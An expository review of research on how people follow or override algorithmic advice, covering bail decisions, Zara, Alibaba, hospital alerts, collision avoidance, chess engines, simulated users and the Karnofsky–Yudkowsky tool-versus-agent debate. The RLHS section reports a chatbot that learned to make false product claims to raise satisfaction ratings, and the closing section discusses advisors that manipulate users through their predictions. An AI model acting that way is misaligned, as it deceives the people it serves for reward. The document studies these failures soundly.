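People also differ in how well they override an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. Such decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so they developed methods to address this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other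 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so a court that banned all overrides would lose these judges' good decisions.

A company can use such differences to decide which cases a person should see. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether a planner would improve a recommended order. If an improvement is unlikely, the system carries out the order automatically. Otherwise, it sends the order to the planner. This automated more than 70% of orders. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the orders they received, and fewer than half of those adjustments (47%) were improvements.

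People sometimes override advice because it serves a different goal from their own. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* relays a Business Insider report that Amazon's warehouse managers repeatedly overrode an AI staffing tool, particularly when it seemed likely to leave their own areas short-staffed. A manager responsible for one area may have good reason to reject a plan that suits the warehouse as a whole.

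People who wrongly override a machine do not necessarily learn from experience to stop. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people find out whether a machine was right only if they act, for example by taking a biopsy. A doctor who overrides a recommendation for a biopsy never learns what it would have found. Even a rational doctor can therefore fail to learn how good the machine is, and may never stop overruling it.

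### Markdown prices at Zara

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) investigated why managers at the fashion retailer Zara rejected advice on clearance prices. At the end of each season, Zara holds a clearance sale that lasts about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager in each country sets the price cuts, usually every week. In a 2008 pilot, a tool that recommended prices raised revenue by almost 6%. But when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it.

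The tool maximised revenue, while managers were used to a rule of thumb based on how quickly stock would run out. The two approaches can lead to different prices. Suppose a shop has 100 shirts left that will be worthless after the sale. At €10 it would sell 60 of them and earn €600, and at €5 it would sell all 100 and earn €500. A manager focused on clearing the shelves would choose €5.

Data from seven sales campaigns fit this explanation. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to deviate from the advice for each additional week needed to sell the remaining stock, and their deviations were 10.8% larger. They were also 6.8% more likely to deviate for each additional price they had to set, whereas franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the tool more when they had more prices to set. A single adherence level for the whole company would not have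 shown this difference.

Zara then changed what the tool displayed. It first added the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, but this had no significant effect on adherence. Later it added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a value was good or bad. Together, the two changes raised adherence among franchise managers by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4% to about 56%, and overall revenue also rose. According to UCLA Anderson Review, adherence rose only slightly among managers of Zara's own stores, who had already begun to take the measure into account.

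Zara did not assign the new displays at random. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared changes over time between groups, so anything else that affected the groups differently could explain part of the increase. Still, their results suggest that a number has little influence on people who cannot interpret it.

### Anticipating overrides in Alibaba's warehouses

Zara left its recommendations unchanged and tried to persuade managers to follow them, whereas Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, changed its recommendations to suit what its workers were likely to do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested Alibaba's approach in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, the clearest published case of a response model in live use.

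Alibaba's original algorithm told warehouse workers which items to pack, in which sequence and in which box, to minimize wasted space. Workers deviated from it for 5.8% of packages. Some used a smaller box than it recommended because they could fold or compress items, which the algorithm did not account for. Others could not or did not want to follow a complicated packing plan, so they took a larger box to save effort. Imdahl reports that about three quarters of the switches were to larger boxes, and that packing then took about 50% longer.

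The new algorithm tries to prevent the switches to larger boxes:

1. A machine-learning model predicts how likely a worker is to reject the recommended box for a larger one.
2. The algorithm selects the orders with a high predicted risk. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the threshold as a probability above 50%.
3. For these "targeted packages", it recommends a larger box from the start. The other recommendations stay the same.

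A worker who would have struggled with the small box before fetching a bigger one now starts with the bigger one. Workers can still reject the advice, including when they see a way to use a smaller box.

The researchers tested the new algorithm from 27 August to 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned each order to the original algorithm or the new one. Among targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box than recommended fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. (A summary by Northwestern University gives slightly different shares, 30.1% and 24.5%.)

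Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe this result as a 19.3% reduction in non-adherence in Alibaba's warehouses. The 19.3% is the relative fall from 29.5% to 23.8%, so it covers only switches to larger boxes among targeted packages. The saving in packing time also applies only to targeted packages.

The effect on the whole warehouse was much smaller. If three quarters of deviations were to larger boxes, workers switched to a larger box for about 4.4% of all packages. They did so for 29.5% of targeted packages under the original algorithm, so at most about 15% of all packages could have been targeted. If those packages took no longer to pack than the rest, the new algorithm reduced total packing time by at most 0.7%. Even so, Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year at Alibaba.

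Workers were about seven times as likely to switch to a larger box for a targeted package as for an average one, so the response model was good at finding the orders that caused trouble. But if it selected only orders with a predicted probability above 50%, it greatly overestimated the risk, since the actual rate was 29.5%. A response model can be useful for choosing cases even when its probabilities are wrong.

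Packing time is better evidence of a benefit than the fall in switching, which is not a benefit in itself. Packing time fell by more than the change in switching seems to explain. If a switch adds 50% to the time for a package, reducing the switching rate from 29.5% to 23.8% would save only about 2.5% of packing time. Some of the remaining saving may have come from workers who would have managed with the small box but could fill a larger one faster.

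Under the original algorithm, workers did not take a larger box for about 70% of targeted packages, so the new algorithm used more cardboard than many orders needed. Miller reports that the savings from fewer delays exceed the extra cost of materials. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call the adjustment ad hoc and would include workers' expected response in the optimisation. The choice of box could then depend on the costs of delay and cardboard as well as the probability that a worker would switch boxes.

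### Alerts for kidney injury and sepsis

Hospital alerts are harder to evaluate, because a change in what staff do may not help the patient. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested one type in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors can miss because early signs may appear only in blood tests. When a patient's results met the standard criteria, software randomly assigned the patient to an alert group or to usual care. Clinicians saw a warning when they opened the record of a patient in the alert group. The software applied a fixed rule, not a learned model, but clinicians still chose whether to act on the warning, as with any other advisory system.

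The trial included 6,030 patients in six hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of those under usual care had died, needed dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen. The alerts had no clear overall benefit, although clinicians in the alert group used some recommended care practices more often.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care. The changes in care that the researchers measured did not appear to explain these deaths. With only two hospitals and a few dozen deaths in each group, chance may have exaggerated the difference. But the result is a strong reason not to assume that an alert is harmless because its information is correct.

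The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, or TREWS, scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports on its use at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that TREWS was also associated with a 1.85-hour reduction in the median time to the first antibiotic order.

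Every patient in the main analysis had an alert, so the 3.3-point difference is between patients whose alerts got a prompt response and those whose alerts got a late response or none. It does not measure the effect of installing TREWS. Staff at a hospital without the system might have recognised many of the same patients just as quickly, especially those with obvious symptoms.

### Why comparing followed with ignored advice misleads

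Staff do not choose at random which alerts to answer. Suppose a sepsis system flags 100 patients with typical symptoms and 100 with confusing ones. However quickly staff respond, 10% of the patients with typical symptoms die, as do 30% of those with confusing symptoms. Staff respond promptly to 80 of the typical cases and 20 of the confusing ones.

| | Prompt response | Died | Late or no response | Died |
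|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Confusing | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 14 | 100 | 26 |

Mortality is 12 percentage points lower after a prompt response, even though responding promptly prevented no deaths. Adams and colleagues adjusted for measured differences such as severity, but not for anything that clinicians noticed and nobody recorded. Treatment effects estimated from old records have the same problem. The bias can also make a prompt response appear harmful, if staff hurry to the patients who look closest to death.

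Gao, Fan and colleagues describe a similar comparison for breathing support, in which Lu and colleagues analysed 1,261 intensive-care stays with a system that uses a language model to help choose between two types of support. Patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendation needed invasive ventilation less often and had a lower risk of death. As with the AI Clinician's matching doses, this may only mean that doctors agreed with the system more often about patients who were likely to do well.

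Child-welfare screening provides evidence that people follow advice selectively. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied a tool that shows a risk score to staff who handle calls. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced. A glitch later caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, which let the researchers check whether staff treated wrong scores differently. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the glitch had made the score wrong. They seem to have used other information to catch some of the errors.

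When staff can often tell good advice from bad, a tool looks more accurate in the cases where they followed it than it is overall. Suppose a tool gives good advice in 800 of 1,000 cases, and staff follow 90% of the good advice and 40% of the bad. They then follow the tool 800 times, and the advice is good in 720 of those cases, or 90%. In the 200 cases where they ignore it, the advice is good in only 80, or 40%. If staff had to follow the tool every time, the advice they followed would be good in 80% of cases rather than 90%, because they would also be following the bad advice they now reject.

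### Randomising advice and recording the first decision

Random assignment removes this selection, but what an experiment measures depends on what the researchers randomise. Wilson and colleagues randomised whether clinicians saw an alert. They compared all patients in the alert group, including those whose doctors ignored the alert, with all patients under usual care. This comparison measures the alert's effect in practice. At Alibaba, every worker received some recommendation, so the experiment showed that one algorithm worked better than another, but not how workers would have done without advice.

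A third possibility is to randomise whether an override takes effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where people can propose changes to an algorithm's prices. In one of two field experiments, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, the researchers blocked some of the proposed changes at random. People had proposed a change for every product in the comparison, so the difference in results isolates the effect of carrying out the changes. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers used a prediction method to identify changes likely to do worse than others and included only those, so the experiment is a poor guide to the value of overrides in general.

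Even a randomised trial can give a misleading estimate if people carry what they learn from one case to the next. The usual analysis assumes that the outcome of one case does not depend on whether the decision maker received advice about other cases. *Designing Experimental Evaluations of Algorithmic Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) analyses several models of human decision-making in which this assumption fails.

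Suppose doctors recognise 50% of kidney injuries without alerts and 80% with them. In a trial, each doctor sees alerts for half of their patients. The alerts remind doctors to look for kidney injury, so they recognise 65% of cases among their other patients, up from 50%. The trial measures an improvement of 15 percentage points, but using alerts for all patients would bring an improvement of 30. A trial can also overestimate the benefit, because doctors who answer alerts for half of their patients might start ignoring them if the hospital extended the alerts to every patient.

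Researchers can reduce the first problem by randomising doctors or whole wards, so that nobody works with and without alerts at the same time. This makes the result less precise, because a trial of 20 wards has only 20 units to assign, even if the wards treat thousands of patients. Researchers who suspect the second problem could also vary how often alerts appear, since a trial with only one frequency provides little evidence about others.

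Randomising access to advice does not show whether the advice changed a particular decision. To find that out, researchers can have users record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, as several of the experiments described earlier did. Researchers can then exclude cases where the user already intended to do what the tool recommended, which a count of followed recommendations would include.

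Recording the first decision takes time and may affect the final one, because people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. In an emergency, the extra step could do harm. A hospital could avoid these problems for most patients by recording first decisions only in a random sample of cases. The records would still not show whether the changed decisions were better, so researchers would also need outcomes from a randomised comparison.

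### Estimating the effect of an updated model

A trial can take years, and by the time it ends, developers may have replaced the model it tested. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use data from an old trial to estimate the effect of a new model. They run the new model on the trial patients' records and check where its predictions would have been correct. The method gives a lower and an upper bound on the effect rather than a single figure, because nobody in the trial saw those predictions.

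The bounds depend on two main assumptions about how predictions affect outcomes. The first, counterfactual correctness, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than a wrong one. The second, about trust, is that doctors rely more on a model that is more accurate for a given type of patient, so for those patients its correct predictions help at least as much as a less accurate model's, and its mistakes do at least as much harm.

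Suppose an old model in a trial made correct diagnoses for 70 of 100 patients, of whom 63 survived. It was wrong about the other 30, of whom 18 survived. Overall, 81 patients survived. A new model, which is more accurate for every type of patient, would have been right about the same 70 patients and about 20 of the other 30. With each diagnosis limited to two possible answers, the assumptions give these bounds:

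| Patients | Survived with the old model | Fewest survivors with the new model | Most survivors with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 whom both models diagnose correctly | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| 20 whom only the new model diagnoses correctly | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 whom both models diagnose wrongly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 81 | 75 | 96 |

The new model corrects two thirds of the old model's mistakes, but the lower bound on survivors is below the 81 who survived with the old model, because doctors who trust the new model more might follow it in the ten cases it still gets wrong. Data from other groups in the trial can narrow the range. Zhang and colleagues add an optional assumption that when a model makes a "neutral" prediction, such as leaving the case to the radiologist, doctors act as they would without a model. This lets them use the outcomes of patients whose doctors had no model. In a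 partly synthetic simulation, their bounds could be more informative than those from earlier methods.

Trial data can contradict the assumptions but cannot prove them. Counterfactual correctness would be false if two models in a trial disagreed and patients did worse, on average, with the one that was right. Zhang and colleagues note that the assumption could fail if doctors act contrary to predictions. The kidney trial is another reason for caution, because more patients at the non-teaching hospitals died when their doctors received a warning based on correct test results.

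The method does not cover performative predictions, such as a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment. It works best when researchers can later check the prediction for every patient, as with a diagnosis of pneumonia from a chest X-ray.

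## Simulation studies: pilots, chess partners and artificial users

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to study in the field. To find out how a collision warning works with pilots who respond slowly, for example, engineers simulate the pilots instead of waiting for near-collisions. Chatbot developers use simulated users mainly because a program can hold thousands of conversations for very little money. In both cases, the accuracy of the results depends on how closely the simulated responses match those of real people.

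### Collision warnings and the pilot's response

Large transport aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. TCAS predicts the aircraft's path by assuming a fixed response, in which the pilot starts the manoeuvre about five seconds after the first advisory.

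Real pilots respond less consistently. In a large set of recorded advisories, the overall probability that a pilot responded was only 0.56. This probability depended most on whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, and on whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach, landing alongside another.

In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, advised the cargo crew to descend and the passenger crew to climb. The cargo crew followed their advice, which was safe only if the passenger crew followed theirs. But an air traffic controller told the passenger crew to descend, and they did. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

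The US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in 2009. Its designers compute the advice from an explicit model of encounters instead of writing rules by hand. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer showed how to include the pilot's response in that computation. They modeled the problem as a Markov decision process with penalties in place of rewards. The penalty is 1 for a near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and 0.01 for a first alert. An alert is therefore worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by at least about one percentage point.

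After a first advisory, the simulated pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second, so the average delay is five seconds. A third of pilots take longer than that, and about one in seven takes longer than ten seconds. If the advice then changes, the chance rises to one in four per second, and the average delay falls to three seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer modelled two kinds of pilot. One usually stops the old manoeuvre before starting the new one, and the other continues the old manoeuvre until the new one begins.

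The best advice differs between the two kinds of pilot. A pilot who keeps descending after the advice has switched to a climb is in more danger than one who has stopped descending, so the system designed for pilots who carry on reverses its advice in more situations, to give them time to respond. It also sometimes tells a descending pilot to descend faster. The system designed for pilots who stop first never did this in the situations that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer plotted, because a new instruction would probably interrupt a descent that was already working.

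They tested each design on half a million simulated encounters, generated by a model built from nine months of radar recordings.

| Warning system | Near-collisions per million: pilots with a fixed delay | Pilots who stop first | Pilots who carry on | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 | 47.5% |
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 58 | 140 | 93 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for pilots who stop first | 59 | 72 | 65 | 12.9% |
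| Optimised for pilots who carry on | 73 | 79 | 67 | 13.0% |

With pilots who stop first, TCAS leads to 269 near-collisions per million encounters, a system designed for a fixed delay leads to 140, and one designed for this kind of pilot leads to 72. About two thirds of the improvement over TCAS therefore comes from the optimisation itself. With fixed-delay pilots, the two designs are practically equal, except that the one that allows for variable pilots gives slightly more alerts.

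Timing explains some of the difference from TCAS. In one simulated encounter, the optimised system told the pilot to descend after 19 seconds, when descending had the lowest expected cost (0.044, compared with 0.046 for giving no advice yet and 0.055 for a climb). TCAS gave the same advice six seconds later, and a near-collision followed.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer chose the probabilities of one in six and one in four to produce the average delays they wanted, rather than fitting them to recorded pilots. Every simulated pilot eventually responds to a first advisory that stays in force. The other aircraft in their encounters has no warning system, so the results do not cover cases like Überlingen. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) had already raised the concern that advice computed from a model may fail where the model misrepresents the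 world.

A response model can also mislead when its average is right. Londner and Moss point out in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that the pilot models in use do not account for the details of each encounter, and that simulations with them may underestimate the risk of collision. Suppose ignoring an advisory is dangerous in 100 of 1,000 encounters, and pilots ignore 20% of advisories overall but 50% in those 100. A simulation that used the overall rate would have pilots ignore 20 advisories in the dangerous encounters instead of 50.

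### A chess engine with a weaker partner

Following a collision warning takes one simple manoeuvre. Other advice works only if the user can continue from the position it leads to, which the users in the five-state example could not do. Chess players have this problem when they copy a computer's move and then cannot find a good follow-up.

Suppose a chess engine and a weak player share a side, and a coin flip decides which of them makes the side's next move. An aggressive move would give the side an 80% chance of winning if the engine plays next, but only 40% if the partner does. A quiet move would give 70% and 65%. The aggressive move is best for an engine playing alone, but with the coin flip the quiet move is better, with an average chance of winning of 67.5% compared with 60%.

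*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess engines built for this situation and tests them in two team games. In the tag-team game, a coin flip before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays, and the two may not consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. Hand and brain is closer to an advisory system because the weak partner always acts.

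The standard strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of the superhuman program AlphaZero. The weak partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players at a chosen level, here roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. Hamade and colleagues tried three ways to make a strong partner for it:

- The "tree" engine searches ahead using only Maia's predictions of likely moves and likely winners.
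- The "expector" considers a few good moves, simulates the next two turns for every result of the coin flips, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
- The "attuned" engine is a copy of Leela with further training on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

All three beat Leela when both sides had Maia as the weak partner. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored 55% to 66.5% in the tag-team game and 55% to 60% in hand and brain. Without partners, they scored at most 14% against Leela. Similarity to the partner was not enough either, because Maia scored only 7.5% in the strong partner's role in the tag-team game.

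In the tag-team game, the expector's moves were slightly weaker than Leela's but led to better play from its partner. The expector's moves reduced its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner's moves reduced that chance by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for those of Leela's partner.

Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side, which has no equivalent when a system advises a patient or a doctor. A version of the expector designed only to trick the opponent scored 62.5%, and one designed only to help its partner scored 57%. The 57% better indicates what an advisor could gain from knowing its user. In hand and brain, the tree engine scored highest even though its choices made its partner's moves slightly worse than Maia's unaided ones. It seems to have won by causing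 the other team to make larger mistakes.

The engines also depended on having the right model of their partner. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, but it planned for a generic player of similar strength. Its median score fell to 53.3%, although it still scored significantly above 50% with 18 of the 23. With imitations of much better players than they were designed for, the tree engine scored 41.5% in the tag-team game and the attuned engine scored 37.5% in hand and brain. With a conventional chess program weakened to the original Maia's level, the expector and the attuned engine each scored 44%. In the matches where they scored below 50%, the engines did worse with the wrong model of their partner than Leela did with none.

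### Guiding a customer who holds the phone

The pilots and chess partners could not ask questions or misunderstand explanations. To simulate conversations, developers use a language model as the user. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) use one in *τ²-Bench* to test AI customer-service agents, which are language models that can also operate software.

In the telecom tasks, a customer's phone has stopped working properly. The agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the customer can check the status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent therefore has to work out the problem and talk the customer through the repair. Another language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer and operates a simulated phone through 30 software functions. A task counts as solved if the phone works at the end.

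Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the phone itself, to separate problem-solving from guiding. When the agent had to work through the customer instead, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. With a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The test design is still useful because it measures how much an agent's success rate drops on the same tasks when it has to advise instead of act.

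Success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Even agents that operated the phone themselves did much worse on long tasks, so guiding the customer was not the only difficulty. Agents tended to do better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian who was easily flustered. When the simulated customer had no described personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

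Barres and colleagues had annotators check conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. They found at least one mistake in 16% of the telecom conversations, and 6% had one that made the task impossible. In the older retail tasks, where the customer has no functions to operate, the figures were 40% and 12%. Restricting what the simulated customer can do makes it more reliable, but reliability here means following the script and continuing the conversation naturally. A real customer might claim to have restarted the phone without doing so, or press the wrong button. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

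### Feedback after the consequences

Developers also use simulated users to train advisors. Many chatbots learn from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. When people rate advice before acting on it, they have to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice can make them too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the feedback later, after simulating what the user does and what happens next. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main example, a shopping chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer does not:

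1. The customer asks which televisions have a required feature, such as 8K resolution, and the chatbot answers.
2. A simulated customer decides which television to buy, if any.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The simulated customer compares this experience with another chatbot's service, and the preferences become training data.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated both the customer and the outcome. Liang and colleagues measured the actual quality of the advice with a utility score. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

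When a chatbot learned from immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people. The participants chose what to ask, saw replies prepared in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and could return it.

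| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have found no difference between a chatbot that helped its customers and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

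The theoretical argument for the method is that the chatbot cannot improve a simulated outcome by describing it more favourably, because the simulation does not depend on the description. This holds even if the simulation contains errors, but those errors still affect the training. A medical chatbot trained with a faulty consequence model could learn to recommend the wrong treatment without learning to deceive. Shopping tasks avoid this problem because a product's listed features determine whether it meets the buyer's requirement.

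Feedback based only on the outcome of the chosen product can also miss omissions. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot truthfully recommended one for $950 but did not mention another with the same feature for $770. The customer never learned about the cheaper one, so feedback based on the purchase could not penalise the omission.

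### How closely simulated users match people

The four simulated humans rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Simulated human | Where its behaviour comes from | Comparison with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Response probabilities chosen by the researchers | None for the pilot's responses |
| Chess partner | Millions of human games | Learned from human moves, but no person played with the new engines |
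| Phone customer | A language model with instructions and a restricted set of actions | Annotators looked for mistakes, but no customers did the tasks |
| Shopper | A language model with instructions | 30 people judged each of 10 scenarios, and 200 people tested the trained chatbots |

To test the simulated shopper, Liang and colleagues compared the language model's preferred store with the majority choice of people in ten scenarios, and the two matched in all ten. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, a simulated user that matched the majority 90% of the time would still get all ten right about a third of the time. The majority choice also hides disagreement between people, which matters if a chatbot serves most customers well and misleads a minority. The experiment with 200 people is stronger evidence because it shows that training on simulated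 shoppers led to better decisions by real ones.

A much larger comparison suggests that this agreement may not extend to longer conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people complete 165 airline and retail tasks from the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulated users, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

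The simulated customers were easier to serve. They usually gave names, order numbers and other details at once, while people revealed them gradually. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, whereas many simulated customers politely tried another approach. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment also did better than real participants.

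Zhou and colleagues combined similarity in behaviour, task success and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. When GPT-5-mini was told to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became closer to theirs, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The score compares averages over many conversations, so a high score would not guarantee that a simulated user would behave like a particular person. The people were also playing assigned roles, and customers with their own money at stake might behave differently.

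Simulated users rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1 giving higher scores than people did for how human the agent seemed and for whether they would use it again. The benchmark's automatic check was also a poor substitute for people's opinions. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. The check compares the final database with one expected result, so it can mark another acceptable solution or a correct refusal as a failure.

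These errors can raise or lower a simulated score, so a developer cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that tested only with simulated users could miss problems that mainly affect those customers.

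### Where simulation helps

Simulation is most useful for rare dangers. With the best collision warning and pilots who stop first, a near-collision occurred about once in 14,000 encounters. Researchers would need more than 400,000 encounters to observe 30 near-collisions in the field, and would have to expose real passengers to each design they compared.

Simulation also makes it cheap to compare many designs. Barres and colleagues could run every task in their benchmark once for about $40. If a ranking of designs stays the same under different assumptions about the user, it is more trustworthy than the individual scores. The optimised collision warnings, for instance, led to fewer near-collisions than TCAS with all three kinds of simulated pilot. But agreement between simulated users is weak evidence if they share a fault, and most of the language models share the fault of being more cooperative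 than people.

A simulation cannot measure what its designers had to assume. The aviation results show what happens if pilots respond after five seconds on average, but not whether they do. For chatbots, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing designs broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Developers who use conversations with people to improve a simulated user should test it on different people and tasks. Otherwise, it may reproduce the conversations it was fitted to without predicting what new users will do.

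## The dispute over whether an advisor should predict its user

A developer with a response model can choose advice by its predicted effect on what people do. Some AI safety researchers think an advisor is safer if it never makes that prediction. They have far more capable systems in mind than the ones described so far, but their argument applies to any program that chooses its words by how it expects people to react.

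### A tool that leaves the user out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. Karnofsky distinguishes two kinds of program. Both use existing data to calculate which action would maximise a stated quantity. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" reports it to the user, along with the action's probable intermediate outcomes and other actions that also score well.

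Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. As he describes it, the program scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings. The driver's reaction is not among the factors he lists, so a misleading display could not improve a route's score. The program therefore has, in his words, "no reason to try to 'trick' me". If more data would help, a tool reports that, and its users decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could run this way, and that it would be much safer than an agent.

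A tool of this kind has a consequence model but no response model, much like the display of predicted effects that Lawton and colleagues propose. It also makes the full-adherence assumption. Suppose a route through a complicated junction takes 20 minutes, but 30% of drivers miss the turn and lose another 15. The route takes 24.5 minutes on average, so a simple route that takes 23 minutes is better. The tool would still rank the complicated route first because it assumes that every driver makes the turn.

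A commenter on Karnofsky's text points out that "predict the outcome of this action" can mean predicting the outcome if people carry out the action or the outcome if the program displays it. These correspond to the value if obeyed and the value in use, and only the first can be estimated without predicting how the driver will respond to the advice.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that showing people a plan is harder than it sounds in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky thought much of the difficulty was in the reporting. When a chess program recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a more powerful program recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people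 could not check the claim. Developers would therefore ask for plans that users can understand. The program would then have to model the user's beliefs and choose between explanations according to how they change those beliefs, so it would need the model of the user's responses that it was supposed to do without.

In an example from the same debate, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The forecast is accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment costs nothing. The program chose this performative prediction because of its effect. Yudkowsky noted that scoring the program on how good the outcome is, instead of how accurate the user's beliefs are, leads to a different failure, because a false statement that leads to a good outcome then scores well.

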